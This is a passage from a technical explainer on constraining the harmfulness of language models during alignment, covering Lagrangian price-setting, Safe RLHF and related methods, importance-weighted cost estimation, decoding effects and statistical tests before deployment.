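| 30 | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 3.14 |

At a price of zero, training makes the policy much riskier than the reference. At a price of 15, B and C still have equal scores, so the new policy keeps the reference policy's 5 to 3 preference for C. Meeting the cost limit requires a price of about 20.08. The expected reward is then 5.20 instead of 5.5, partly because the policy still refuses a fifth of the time, as the reference does.

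Each price now has exactly one best policy, so a binary search over prices can find the policy. The search starts with a range from 0 to 40 and tries 20. The expected cost at that price is just above 0.2, so the search moves to the upper half of the range and repeats. Twelve trials narrow the range to about 0.01.

If β is very small, the price has to be set much more precisely. With β = 0.1, raising the price from 15 to 16 cuts the expected cost from 0.35 to 0.11, whereas with β = 2 the same change only cuts it from 0.31 to 0.29.

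### Alternating between the model and the price

In Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues (2023) adjusted the price while training the model. They limited the average cost instead of the cost of each response because it is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning that every possible response is safe.

The method needs a cost model with a meaningful zero, because the price rises or falls depending on which side of the threshold the average cost lies. Comparisons between responses can't supply one, so Dai and colleagues also train on labels. With C for the model's cost score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), the training loss adds two kinds of term:

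- −log σ(C(more harmful response) − C(less harmful response)) for each pair;
- −log σ(s × C(response)) for each response, where s is +1 if raters called it harmful and −1 if they called it harmless.

The label term in effect compares each response with an imaginary one that has zero cost and lies exactly on the border between safe and unsafe. Harm fell much less when the cost came from a plain safety classifier trained without comparisons. Pandit and colleagues object that the comparisons can outweigh the labels. Five responses to one prompt have five labels but ten pairs, and in their toy example this imbalance gives a harmless response a positive cost.

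In each training step, the language model answers a batch of prompts, and the reward and cost models score the answers. The program then adjusts the language model's weights to increase

(E[r] − λE[c]) / (1 + λ),

with a KL penalty. Dividing by 1 + λ prevents the adjustments from growing with the price. Finally the program updates the price:

log λ_new = log λ + α × λ × (average cost − threshold).

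The average cost is a moving average over recent batches, and α sets how fast λ changes. Updating the logarithm of λ keeps λ positive. In the first round of training, λ started at 1 and α was 0.01, so an average cost 5 units over the threshold would raise λ by about 5% in one step.

Dai and colleagues ran three rounds, each with new preference data and new reward and cost models. From the second round, they added prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers. According to human raters, the share of harmful responses on their evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% for the original Alpaca-7B to 2.45%. Helpfulness rose by 364 Elo points, which on the usual Elo scale means that raters would find the new model's answer more helpful than Alpaca-7B's about 89% of the time. These gains come from the new data, prompts and models as well as from the changing price on cost.

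### Why the price can oscillate

Suppose the example has no KL penalty, the policy always gives the highest-scoring response, and the price changes at each step by the amount the cost is over or under the limit. At a price of 14.95 the policy gives C, which is 0.3 over the limit, so the price rises to 15.25. The policy then gives B, which is 0.1 under the limit, so the price falls to 15.15, then 15.05, then 14.95, where the cycle starts again.

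Over a full cycle, the policy gives C once and B three times, so the average policy is the best one, with reward 5.5 and cost 0.2. But a developer who stops training at any point has a model that always gives B or always gives C.

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) points out that this is a general weakness of alternating updates. The guarantees typically cover the average over training, while developers deploy the last model. In the simplest version of the paper's example, one player adjusts x to raise the product xy and the other adjusts y to lower it. The solution is x = y = 0, but simultaneous updates spiral away from it. With a step size of 0.1, the distance from the solution grows by about 0.5% per step, so after 1,000 steps it is about 145 times as large.

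A developer could recover the average policy by saving the model at many points during training and picking one at random for each request. This would require storing and serving many large models. Averaging their weights would produce a single model, but it might not behave like the average policy.

A KL penalty makes the policy change gradually with the price, but according to Li and colleagues, it doesn't generally extend the usual guarantees to the last policy. They propose "optimistic" updates, which first update the policy and the price provisionally, then return to the starting point and make the actual update using information from the provisional one. They prove that the last policy approaches the best one if the policy can be any distribution over responses. For a neural network, they prove only that the last policy gets near the best one, at a distance that depends on estimation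 errors and the network's flexibility.

The augmented Lagrangian is an older remedy, which Li, Kim and Herbert (2026) use in simulated control tasks in *Constrained Flow Policy Updates*. They explain that an ordinary multiplier adds up past violations, so it can still be high after the policy has returned to the limit, or low when the cost starts to rise again. The augmented version sets the marginal price at λ + ρ × (cost − limit), or zero if that is negative, so the price responds immediately to the current excess.

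With λ = 15 and ρ = 10, applying this charge to the average cost in the example gives a value of 5.45 for always giving B, 5.05 for always giving C, and 5.5 for the mixture at the limit. The mixture, which is the best policy, is now the only one with the highest value, even without a KL penalty. The paper instead applies the charge to the estimated future cost of each action. On all seven of its tasks, the average final cost was within the budget and the reward was competitive with that of other methods. Whether the method works as well for language models is an open question.

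### Solving for the price first

In their work on one-shot alignment, Huang and colleagues avoid the oscillation by finding the price before they train the model. Every quantity in the dual function is an average over responses from the reference policy, so one fixed set of scored responses is enough to estimate the function. Trying another price then requires arithmetic on the stored scores instead of another training run. The same scores also work for other thresholds and values of β.

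They sampled 128 responses from Alpaca-7B for each of 1,000 prompts and scored them with the Safe RLHF reward and cost models. They then minimised the estimated dual function to find λ, and trained the language model once with r − λc as the reward.

They trained the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a model to favour the preferred response in each of many pairs, without a separate reinforcement learning stage. A program generated the preferences, labelling a response as preferred with probability σ(d), where d is its r − λc minus that of the other response in the pair. A response that scored 2 points higher was therefore preferred about 88% of the time.

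A second version needs no reward or cost model. It first uses DPO to train one model for helpfulness alone and another for safety alone. By the closed form above, β times the logarithm of the ratio between such a model's probability for a response and the reference policy's equals the response's score plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. These scaled log-ratios can therefore replace the scores that the reward and cost models would have provided.

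To test the predictions, Huang and colleagues chose eight safety margins over the reference policy, from −1.4 to 5.4, and trained a model at the calculated price for each. The measured improvements were close to the predicted ones, and the models nearly met the margins. This is good evidence that a single training run can produce the policy the calculation describes. But they used the same cost model to calculate the price and measure the result, so the test can't show whether people would find the responses that much safer. In separate comparisons judged by GPT-4 Turbo, the version with reward and cost models gave the best trade-offs between helpfulness and safety among the methods tested.

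### Leaving the weights unchanged

LARA also solves for the price first, but then skips the training. For each request, it draws several complete responses from the original model and returns the one with the highest r − λc. (It can also guide the choice of each token, but then the price is only a heuristic.) Skipping the training makes the limit easy to change, but the operator has to generate many responses for every one that a user sees.

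Chittepu and colleagues calibrated the price on 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each. To allow for differences between these prompts and the ones the model will receive in use, they repeated the binary search on 10,000 random resamples of the data, which took about two minutes, and chose a cautious price near the top of the resulting range. They then tightened the threshold step by step for Llama-3.2-3B, choosing among 20 responses to each prompt:

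| Threshold | Price λ | Measured average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none | no feasible policy |

With a limit of −3, the model is already within the limit, so the price is zero. Between −4.25 and −4.50, the price rises tenfold. By then, almost every response is one of the least harmful of its 20, and reducing cost further greatly reduces reward.

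They also prove a bound on the error in the price, which shrinks as the numbers of prompts and responses grow. The bound is much too pessimistic to be useful in practice. In the three-response example with β = 2 and prices up to 40, it would require more than 10^50 responses per prompt. The measured costs are better evidence that a small calibration set is enough.

On 1,024 test prompts, LARA with complete responses had the best trade-off among the methods that leave the weights unchanged, as measured by reward and cost models, but Safe RLHF did better. Safe RLHF also came first when GPT-4o-mini was the judge, but changing LARA's price made little difference to the judge's ratings. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this small difference to the judge. Its ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models, so it may have rated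 overall quality instead. Alternatively, a higher price may mainly remove responses that only the cost model scores as harmful. Human safety labels could help decide between the two explanations.

### When no price is high enough

All three methods assume that some policy has an expected cost strictly below the limit. To see why, suppose the limit in the example is zero. Always refusing meets this limit exactly, and no policy can go below it. But with a KL penalty, the best policy at any finite price still gives B and C small probabilities, so raising the price never brings its expected cost down to zero.

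A policy whose expected cost is below the limit gives an upper bound on the right price λ. With the threshold at 0.2 again and β = 2, always refusing has an expected cost 0.2 below the limit. Its reward of 1 minus a KL penalty of about 3.2 gives an objective of −2.2. At the right price, this objective plus 0.2λ can't exceed the best achievable value, which is about 5.0, so the price is at most (5.0 + 2.2)/0.2 = 36. If the expected cost were only 0.01 below the limit, the same argument would give a bound in the hundreds.

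If no policy can meet the threshold in Safe RLHF, λ would keep growing and the objective (E[r] − λE[c])/(1 + λ) would approach −E[c]. Training would then stop rewarding helpfulness and only reduce cost. A λ that climbs without settling is a reason to check whether the threshold is achievable.

### What changes when the policy is a network

The theory assumes that the policy's probabilities can be chosen freely. The average of two policies is then also a policy, and the objective is concave, so the value of the averaged policy is at least the average of the two policies' values. These properties may not hold when the policy is determined by a network's weights.

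Suppose a small network can mix A with B, or A with C, but not B with C. Its best policy within the limit refuses (A) with probability 0.6 and gives C with probability 0.4, for an expected reward of 4.6. No price makes this policy score highest. At a price of 15, its average score is 1.6, while B and C each score 2.5. At every other price, A, B or C alone also scores higher than this policy. The lowest value of the dual function is still 5.5, so the bound is 0.9 above the best reward the network can achieve within the limit.

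Large language models are much more flexible than this. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) prove in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning* that methods based on the dual function can find the best constrained policy up to a "parametrization gap". They tested their approach on two public sets of human preferences. As Li and colleagues describe it, the method trains the model nearly to completion at each price before changing the price. This takes a lot of computation, and even then it only approximates the best network for that price. The theorem is reassuring if the gap is small, but measuring the gap directly would require knowing the best free policy, which nobody can compute exactly for ordinary text.

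One-shot training is more exposed to this problem, because it sets the price as if the network could represent every policy and never corrects it. The proof that its final training stage reaches the best policy makes the same assumption. The close match between predicted and measured safety suggests that the gap was small for Alpaca-7B on those prompts. A developer working with another model should measure the cost after training and may have to adjust the price and train again.

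### The case for a fixed penalty

Pandit and colleagues argue that developers don't need to find the right price at all. Their method, Certifiable Safe RLHF, maximises

E[r] − λ max(E[c] − d, 0)

with a fixed λ. Unlike the Lagrangian, this gives no refund for staying below the limit, and that makes a considerable difference. Take λ = 20 in the example, without a KL penalty. Starting from B, each extra percentage point of C adds 0.06 to the expected reward and 0.004 to the expected cost. Below the limit there is no charge, so giving C more often is worthwhile. Above it, each extra point costs 0.08 in penalty and is no longer worthwhile. The best policy therefore gives C exactly 25% of the time.

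Any penalty weight above 15 gives the same result, whereas maximising r − 20c would give B every time. With the KL penalty and reference policy used earlier, any weight above about 20.08 works. A developer only needs to choose a weight that is certainly high enough, which is a strong argument for the method.

Their theorem shows that if rewards lie between −R and R, a weight of at least R/ε keeps the expected cost no more than ε above the limit, with at least as much expected reward as the best feasible policy. The proof assumes that the best feasible policy has an average reward of at least zero, which may not hold for a reward model whose zero is arbitrary. Doubling the weight to 2R/ε removes the need for this assumption.

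They tested the method together with a new cost model, trained on 2,500 responses labelled safe or unsafe. On 1,172 prompts, human raters judged the resulting language model's responses more harmless than Safe RLHF's in 677 cases and less harmless in 455. They judged its responses more helpful in 602 cases and less helpful in 503. On 120 jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into giving harmful answers, their cost model classified 106 of its responses as safe, compared with 22 of Safe RLHF's.

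Some of the evidence against fixed weights comes from Safe RLHF itself. Dai and colleagues trained models on r − νc with seven fixed values of ν from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high values improved one goal but worsened the other, and even the moderate values of 1 and 2 gave smaller improvements than a changing weight. This doesn't refute Pandit and colleagues, whose penalty stops at the limit. Nor does it rule out an ordinary fixed weight, since the right value may have been between two of those tested.

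The results of Pandit and colleagues raise a more serious doubt. When they fixed λ at 30, every response was safe by their cost model's standard, but many had low rewards, even though in theory a weight well above the right price does no harm. They conclude that the high weight suppresses responses that are safe and potentially useful. This is probably because training moves in finite steps. Whenever the average cost is over the limit, the update includes the full penalty, and a large weight can push the policy's average cost far below the limit before the penalty switches off. They say the choice of weight depends on the task, so it still needs some tuning.

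They also say that in practice they use a moderate weight instead of the one the theorem requires, which weakens the guarantee. If rewards go up to 10 and the weight is 30, the theorem allows the average cost to exceed the limit by 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the penalty. Both the cost model and the penalty differed in the comparison with Safe RLHF, and Pandit and colleagues leave separating their effects to future work. A fair test would train one model with a fixed penalty and another with a changing price, using the same cost model, prompts and threshold.

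## How sampling from the policy enters the constraint

The expected cost is an average over responses sampled from the policy, so changing the policy can change the expected cost even if the cost of every response stays the same. In the three-response example, the costs are always 0, 0.1 and 0.5, but the expected cost is 0.28 for the reference policy, 0.49 after training on reward alone with β = 2, and 0.20 after training at a price of 20.08. A measurement of expected cost applies only to the policy that produced the responses, so developers have to repeat or correct it whenever the policy changes.

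### Estimating the average cost

With three responses, anyone can add up the terms of the expectation. For real text the sum has a term for every possible response to every prompt, so developers estimate it instead. They draw n prompts from the traffic, draw a response to each from the policy, score the responses and take the average:

estimate of E[c] = (c(x₁,a₁) + … + c(xₙ,aₙ)) / n.

Statisticians call this a Monte Carlo estimate. It is correct on average, and its typical error is the standard deviation of the cost divided by √n, where n is the number of responses. The constrained policy in the example gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30, and its cost has a standard deviation of 0.2. For a batch of 128 responses, the typical error is 0.018, so about 95% of batches have an average cost between 0.165 and 0.235. Reducing the error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many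 responses.

Costs vary between prompts as well as between responses, so one response to each of many prompts usually gives a better estimate of expected cost than many responses to each of a few. Even the wording of a prompt can matter a great deal. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model rephrase each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without any attempt at trickery. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimate that Llama-3.1-8B gives a harmful response about once in eight million draws, but for the worst rewording it does so 28% of the time.

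### The gradient of expected cost

To reduce the expected cost, a training program has to know how it changes with the network's weights. For one prompt, and with ∇ for the derivative with respect to the weights,

∇E[c] = Σ ∇π(a|x) c(x,a).

Only π has a derivative here, because the cost of a given response doesn't depend on the weights. This is still a sum over all responses, and the terms ∇π(a|x) are not probabilities, so the program can't sample from them. But the derivative of a logarithm is ∇log π = ∇π/π, so we can replace ∇π with π × ∇log π:

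∇E[c] = Σ π(a|x) c(x,a) ∇log π(a|x) = E[c(x,a) ∇log π(a|x)].

This formula, the score-function gradient, is an expectation under the policy, so an average over sampled responses can estimate it. The estimate requires only each response's cost and the derivative of its log-probability, which is a sum over the response's tokens. It doesn't require differentiating the cost, so the cost can come from a human rater or a price list, and it doesn't matter that text is discrete. Replacing c with r − λc gives the gradient for training with a cost weight of λ.

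Suppose the network in the example has one adjustable number for each response, and the probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of these numbers. For C's number, the derivative of the log-probability is 0.7 if the draw is C and −0.3 otherwise. Multiplying by the cost gives 0 for a draw of A, −0.03 for B and 0.35 for C. The average over draws is the gradient, 0.09, so increasing C's number by 0.1 would raise the expected cost by about 0.009. The estimate from a single draw has a standard deviation of 0.17, almost twice the gradient.

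A standard way to reduce this noise, described in *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), is to subtract a constant, called a baseline, from every cost. Because the probabilities always add up to one, ∇log π averages to zero, so this doesn't change the average gradient. With a baseline of 0.2, the three values become 0.06, 0.03 and 0.21. Their average is still 0.09, but the standard deviation falls to 0.08. In *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) do this for rewards, using the average reward of responses to the same prompt as the baseline.

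Long responses add more noise, because one cost multiplies the derivatives of all the tokens, including those that had nothing to do with the harm. *COPC* (2026) shows that the variance of a response's gradient is the sum of the variances of its tokens' terms, plus twice the covariance of each pair of terms. A 1,000-token response has 499,500 pairs, so even weak correlations can add up.

### When a batch misses the worst responses

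Suppose a policy usually gives B, which has a cost of 0.1, but once in a thousand times gives a disastrous response G, which has a cost of 100. Its expected cost is 0.2, right at the limit. About 88% of the time, a batch of 128 responses contains no G, and its average cost is 0.1. With one G the average is 0.88, and with more it is higher still, so no batch gives an estimate close to 0.2.

The gradient has the same problem. G's cost contributes nothing to the update in 88% of batches and dominates it in the rest. Capping every cost at 10 would make training smoother, but it would also reduce G's contribution to the expected cost from 0.1 to 0.01, making the policy look much safer than it is.

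The multiplier λ depends on these estimates too. In this example it would fall after most batches and then jump. Even without rare disasters, a policy exactly at the limit appears to be over it in roughly half of the batches, so λ keeps moving. For the constrained policy, raising λ by 1 from 20.08 lowers the expected cost by about 0.02. This is close to the typical error in an estimate from a batch of 128, so one batch is hardly enough to distinguish the right λ from one that is too low by 1.

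Dai and colleagues set the Lagrange multiplier using a moving average of the cost, which reduces this noise. But the average includes costs from earlier versions of the policy, so the multiplier responds late when the policy changes. Updating the multiplier in smaller steps also reduces the noise and delays the response.

### Estimating cost from another policy's responses

Developers often have many scored responses from the reference policy and want to know the cost of a new policy before any user sees it. Prinster and colleagues give the identity that makes this possible. Multiplying and dividing each term of the expected cost by π_ref(a|x) gives

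E_π[c] = E_ref[w(x,a) c(x,a)], where w(x,a) = π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x).

Each reference response counts in proportion to how much more or less likely it is under the new policy, a technique called importance weighting. In the example, the reference policy gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the ratios are about 1.01, 1.66 and 0.60. The estimate is correct on average:

0.2 × 1.01 × 0 + 0.3 × 1.66 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.20.

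The reference policy must be able to give every response that the new policy can. If it never gave C, no weighting of its responses could account for C's cost. Prinster and colleagues also warn that a developer who compares many candidate policies and picks the least conservative one that looks safe will tend to pick one that is riskier than estimated.

The estimate gets noisier as the new policy differs more from the reference policy. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, the number of responses divided by the average of w² under the reference policy. That average is 1 for identical policies and about 1.21 in the example, so 1,000 reference responses give about as precise an estimate as 830 responses from the new policy.

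Longer responses make this much worse. *VESPO* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that the ratio for a response is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so its variance grows exponentially with length. Suppose each token is a choice between two words that are equally likely under the reference policy, and the new policy gives one of them a probability of 0.55. Each token's ratio is then 1.1 or 0.9.

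| Tokens in the response | Average of w² | What a million reference responses are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 990,000 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 370,000 |
| 1,000 | 21,000 | 48 |

At 1,000 tokens, a typical reference response has a ratio of about 0.007. The average ratio is still 1 because rare responses have very large ratios. A sample that misses them will usually underestimate the cost.

Most remedies reduce the noise but add some bias. The simplest is to cap the ratio. In the example, a cap of 1.2 lowers the estimate from 0.20 to 0.186. When costs can't be negative, a cap can only lower the estimate. Another method uses the geometric mean of the token ratios. A 100-token response with a true ratio of 2.7 and a 1,000-token response with a true ratio of 21,000 would then both get a weight of 1.01.

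Shen and colleagues' own method reduces large ratios smoothly. A 30-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics with this method averaged 70.0% accuracy on four tests, compared with 59.1% for the best alternative. With their settings for responses that score below average, a response that has become five times as likely gets only 4% of the weight of one whose probability hasn't changed. This helps keep training stable, but these weights would be a poor way to check a cost limit, because they discount the bad responses that have become more common.

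The ratios matter even when developers try to use only fresh responses. Zheng and colleagues point out that one program usually generates the responses and another trains the model, and that the two compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights because of small numerical differences. The mismatch is larger in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each token, because the programs may select different parts. In experiments using hundreds of thousands of hours of processor time, training was most stable with fresh responses and a correction for this mismatch.

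The correction weights each token separately. This approximates the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for the whole response well only if the policies are very close. For 100 tokens with a ratio of 1.01 each, the approximation gives 1 + 100 × 0.01 = 2, while the true product is 1.01^100 ≈ 2.7.

*Advantage Matching* (2026) reports that the average ratio for whole responses moved away from 1 during training, and attributes this to a mismatch between the two policies. If the sampling policy can produce every response, the exact average is 1 no matter how large the mismatch is, so the sample may have missed the rare large ratios. Either explanation would be a reason to distrust a cost estimate based on these ratios.

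### Sampling from an unsafe model on purpose

Importance weighting can also reduce noise if the developer chooses the sampling policy well. For example, to estimate the expected cost of the policy that gives G once in a thousand times, the developer can sample from one that gives G and B equally often. Each G then has a ratio of 0.002, which turns its cost of 100 into 0.2. Each B has a ratio of about 2, which turns its cost of 0.1 into about 0.2. The expected cost is also about 0.2, so any one draw estimates it almost exactly.

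This ideal sampling policy is usually impossible to construct for a real model, but Angell and colleagues approximate it. They make harmful responses more common by adding a vector to the model's internal activations, then sample from the altered model and weight the results by the likelihood ratio. They can also switch back to the original model after the first few tokens. The remaining tokens then have a ratio of 1, which avoids much of the problem with long responses.

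With 500 samples, the method could estimate probabilities of harm of around one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful response 95% of the time. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling for comparable estimates. It requires access to the model's weights, and as with any such estimate, the results depend on the judge that labels responses as harmful.

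### The decoding procedure is part of the policy

A network assigns probabilities to tokens, and a decoding procedure turns those probabilities into the text users receive. The most familiar decoding setting is the temperature T. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature below 1 shifts probability towards likely tokens, and a temperature above 1 shifts it towards unlikely ones. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

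Another common procedure is best-of-N selection, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. The table applies three procedures to the constrained policy from the example, treating each response as a single choice.

| Procedure | A | B | C | Expected reward | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw one response | 20% | 50% | 30% | 5.2 | 0.20 |
| Always take the likeliest | 0% | 100% | 0% | 4.0 | 0.10 |
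| Draw four, keep the highest reward | 0.2% | 24% | 76% | 8.6 | 0.40 |

The weights are the same in every row, but the expected cost ranges from half the limit to twice the limit. Taking the most likely response isn't always safer than sampling. The reference policy's most likely response is C, so always choosing it would raise the expected cost from 0.28 to 0.5.

A cost limit applies to the weights together with the decoding settings, so changing either means measuring the expected cost again. Dai and colleagues sampled training responses at a temperature of 1.2 but used greedy decoding for their plots of reward and cost. The plotted costs therefore come from a different policy than the one whose average cost set the Lagrange multiplier.

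### Whether best-of-N selection reaches the constrained optimum

Chittepu and colleagues propose LARA, which calibrates a multiplier on cost and then selects among responses from an unchanged model. They say that for best-of-N selection this "corresponds directly to the expected-cost constrained optimum". To test this on the example, suppose we draw four responses from the reference policy and keep the one with the highest r − 20.08c. The scores are about 1 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C, so we keep C only if all four draws are C, which happens 6% of the time. The expected cost is about 0.11, although a multiplier of 20.08 was supposed to give 0.20.

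The difference arises because that multiplier was calculated for the policy that is optimal under a KL penalty with β = 2. That policy still gives C 30% of the time, because the penalty keeps it near the reference. Best-of-N selection doesn't use β, and how far it moves from the reference depends on N. With a multiplier of 20.08, the expected cost is 0.28 with one draw, 0.18 with two and 0.11 with four.

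A developer can still use best-of-four selection, but should set the price by measuring the cost of the selected responses:

| Price | Ranking of responses | Expected reward | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 15 | C, B, A | 9.6 | 0.47 |
| 15 to 18 | B, C, A | 5.4 | 0.195 |
| 18 to 30 | B, A, C | 3.8 | 0.11 |
| above 30 | A, B, C | 2.6 | 0.07 |

A multiplier of 16 or 17 on the expected cost keeps the policy within the limit and gives an expected reward of 5.4, slightly more than the KL-penalised optimum's 5.2. The policy achieves this by moving further from the reference policy, with a KL divergence of 0.52 instead of 0.10.

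An operator can get closer to the original optimum by choosing among the n draws at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(score/β). *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that this converges to the KL-penalised optimum as n grows, and that the relative shortfall in reward shrinks in proportion to 1/n. In the example, four draws at a price of 20.08 give an expected cost of 0.22, which approaches 0.20 with more draws. Ordinary best-of-N instead approaches the policy that always gives the highest-scoring response, which in the example is B, with a cost of 0.10. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) treats that policy as a limiting case of the KL-penalised one.

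There is a good argument for a weaker version of the claim, that this kind of selection can be a nearly optimal way to trade score against distance from the reference. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies a variant in which N is random. When scores are converted to ranks, the variant's KL divergence from the reference is at most 0.007 above the lowest possible for the same expected reward. But the number of draws determines the point on the trade-off, so a cost multiplier calibrated for a chosen β may not give the intended cost.

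In LARA's tests, the measured cost nevertheless stayed close to every threshold that required a positive Lagrange multiplier, perhaps because Chittepu and colleagues used 20 responses per prompt for both calibration and selection. If β is small compared with the differences in score, calibration puts nearly all the weight on the highest-scoring of the 20 responses, so it effectively measures the cost of best-of-20 selection. That would also explain why they warn against using a smaller N for selection than for calibration, since the warning would be unnecessary if the multiplier were right for every N.

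### Measured effects on harmful responses

Recent tests suggest that a higher temperature makes refusals less consistent, but doesn't necessarily make the average response more harmful. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four models 876 harmful prompts at four temperatures, with five random seeds each. Llama-3.1-8B's five responses differed in label (refusal, partial answer or full compliance) on 5.1% of prompts at temperature 0 and 23.6% at temperature 1. But across the models, full compliance was least common at temperature 1, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests that some responses may have become too incoherent to count as compliance.

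*SafeChain* (2025) seems to show the opposite. Its safety score for a 7-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 fell from 30% to below 20% as the temperature rose to 1.2. However, this score counts a prompt as safe only if all of several responses are safe, so less consistent responses can lower it even if the average harm stays the same. A temperature change may therefore cause more prompts to produce at least one unsafe response while the average harm stays within its limit.

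The effect of sampling also depends on how the model would have responded at temperature zero. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) tested models at an unusually high temperature of 2. On prompts that the models answered harmlessly with greedy decoding, only 0.72% to 1.40% of the sampled responses were harmful. Refusals were less stable. On prompts that the models refused with greedy decoding, 43% of the sampled responses departed from the greedy refusal within four tokens, and about half of those no longer began with a recognisable refusal. The paper's remedy is to generate the opening greedily and keep it if it signals a refusal.

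For best-of-N selection, the scoring rule matters most. When Chittepu and colleagues selected the best of 20 responses by reward alone, a separate cost model rated the selected responses as highly harmful. Including cost in the score, with a calibrated weight, gave a much better balance between reward and harm.

Asking the same question repeatedly has the most striking effect. Angell and colleagues gave five models 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, and counted the requests that led to at least one harmful response:

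| Model | One greedy response | 10,000 responses at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The probability of harm is the same on every draw, but a user who keeps asking until a harmful response appears is in effect running best-of-N selection with harm as the reward. If one response in 10,000 to a prompt is harmful, the policy easily meets a 0.1% limit on the violation rate, yet a user who sends that prompt 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting a harmful response. Keeping that chance below 1% would require a violation rate of about one in a million on that prompt, or a cap on how many times a user can send it.

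## Checking the limit before deployment

A policy trained to meet a cost limit can still exceed it in use, for example because training stopped while the policy's expected cost was above the limit or because someone later changed the decoding settings. The developer should therefore estimate the policy's expected cost before releasing it. The estimate comes from a finite number of responses, so a policy slightly over the limit can appear to meet it by chance.

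### How many responses a test needs

The simplest test uses n prompts that the developer did not use to train the policy or to set its penalty weight on cost. The developer draws one response to each, using the decoding settings that users will get, and averages the costs. If the policy's true expected cost is exactly at the limit d, this average will be below d about half of the time. The developer therefore releases the policy only if the average plus a margin is at most d.

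For costs between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin that works for any distribution of costs:

margin = √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

Here δ is the highest acceptable chance that the true expected cost exceeds the measured average plus the margin. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, and a margin of 0.05 requires about 600 responses. If the limit is 0.2, the measured average must then be at most 0.15.

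If the cost is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and the test finds no violations, a direct calculation requires far fewer responses than Hoeffding's inequality. A policy that violates a rule once in 10,000 responses on average has probability 0.9999^n of producing n responses without a violation. This probability falls to 5% at about 30,000 responses. Hoeffding's inequality would require 150 million for the same confidence, because it allows for costs that vary far more than these do.

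| What the developer wants to show, with 95% confidence | Responses needed |
|---|---|
| Expected cost at most 0.05 above the measured average | 600 |
| Expected cost at most 0.01 above the measured average | 15,000 |
| Violation rate below 1 in 100, with no violation found | 300 |
| Violation rate below 1 in 10,000, with no violation found | 30,000 |
| Violation rate below 1 in 10,000, with one violation found | 47,000 |

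If the developer sets a separate limit for each category of prompt, they must test a separate sample for each. With ten categories, they need about 1,060 responses per category to get a margin of 0.05 in each and 95% confidence in all ten results together.

Student's t-test, a common alternative, bases the margin on the measured spread of the costs. If their standard deviation is 0.2, as for the constrained policy in the earlier example, 600 responses give a margin of only 0.013. But the t-test assumes that the average cost follows a bell curve, which is a poor approximation when harms are rare. If a policy violates a rule once in 1,000 responses, a sample of 600 contains no violation 55% of the time. The measured spread and the margin are then both zero, so the policy passes even if the limit is one violation per million responses.

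The labels also have to be accurate enough to check the limit. Of the 94 responses that the Safe RLHF cost model marked as safe in the comparison by Pandit and colleagues, an expert judged 8 unsafe. If a cost model misses violations this often, even 30,000 responses without a recorded violation can't establish that the true rate is below 1 in 10,000.

### Why choosing among policies biases the test

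Developers rarely test just one policy. They may train twenty versions, test them all and release the most helpful one that passes. Suppose all twenty are slightly over the limit, and the test wrongly passes such a policy 5% of the time. If each version has its own test responses, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The most helpful versions tend to be the riskiest, so the developer is likely to release one that passed by chance. Decision theorists call this the optimiser's curse. It happens even when each policy's cost estimate is right on average, because the choice favours policies whose estimates are too low.

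*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) analyses a simple case that shows how much the number of candidates matters. A program chooses between several risky settings, all with the same violation rate, and one safe setting that never causes a violation. It goes through the risky settings in order, takes the first whose test result is good enough, and uses the safe one if none is. Suppose each risky setting has a true violation rate of 30%, the limit is 20%, and each setting is tested on 100 responses. Each risky setting then has only a 0.9% chance of passing. With 10 risky settings, the program picks a risky one 9% of the time, and the expected violation rate is 2.6%. With 100 the expected rate is 18%, and with 1,000 it reaches 30% because the program almost always finds a setting that passes by luck.

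The cleanest fix is to choose the policy on one set of prompts and test it once on another. The second set can't have influenced the choice, so the ordinary margin is valid. If the policy fails and the developer retrains the model and tests it again on the same prompts, those prompts now influence the choice, so the margin no longer holds.

The other repair is to use one dataset for both purposes and lower the limit to make up for it. For costs between 0 and 1, Aldirawi and colleagues prove that choosing among m settings with n data points can raise the expected cost above the limit by at most

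√(ln(2m)/(2n)) + 1/(2√(2n ln(2m))).

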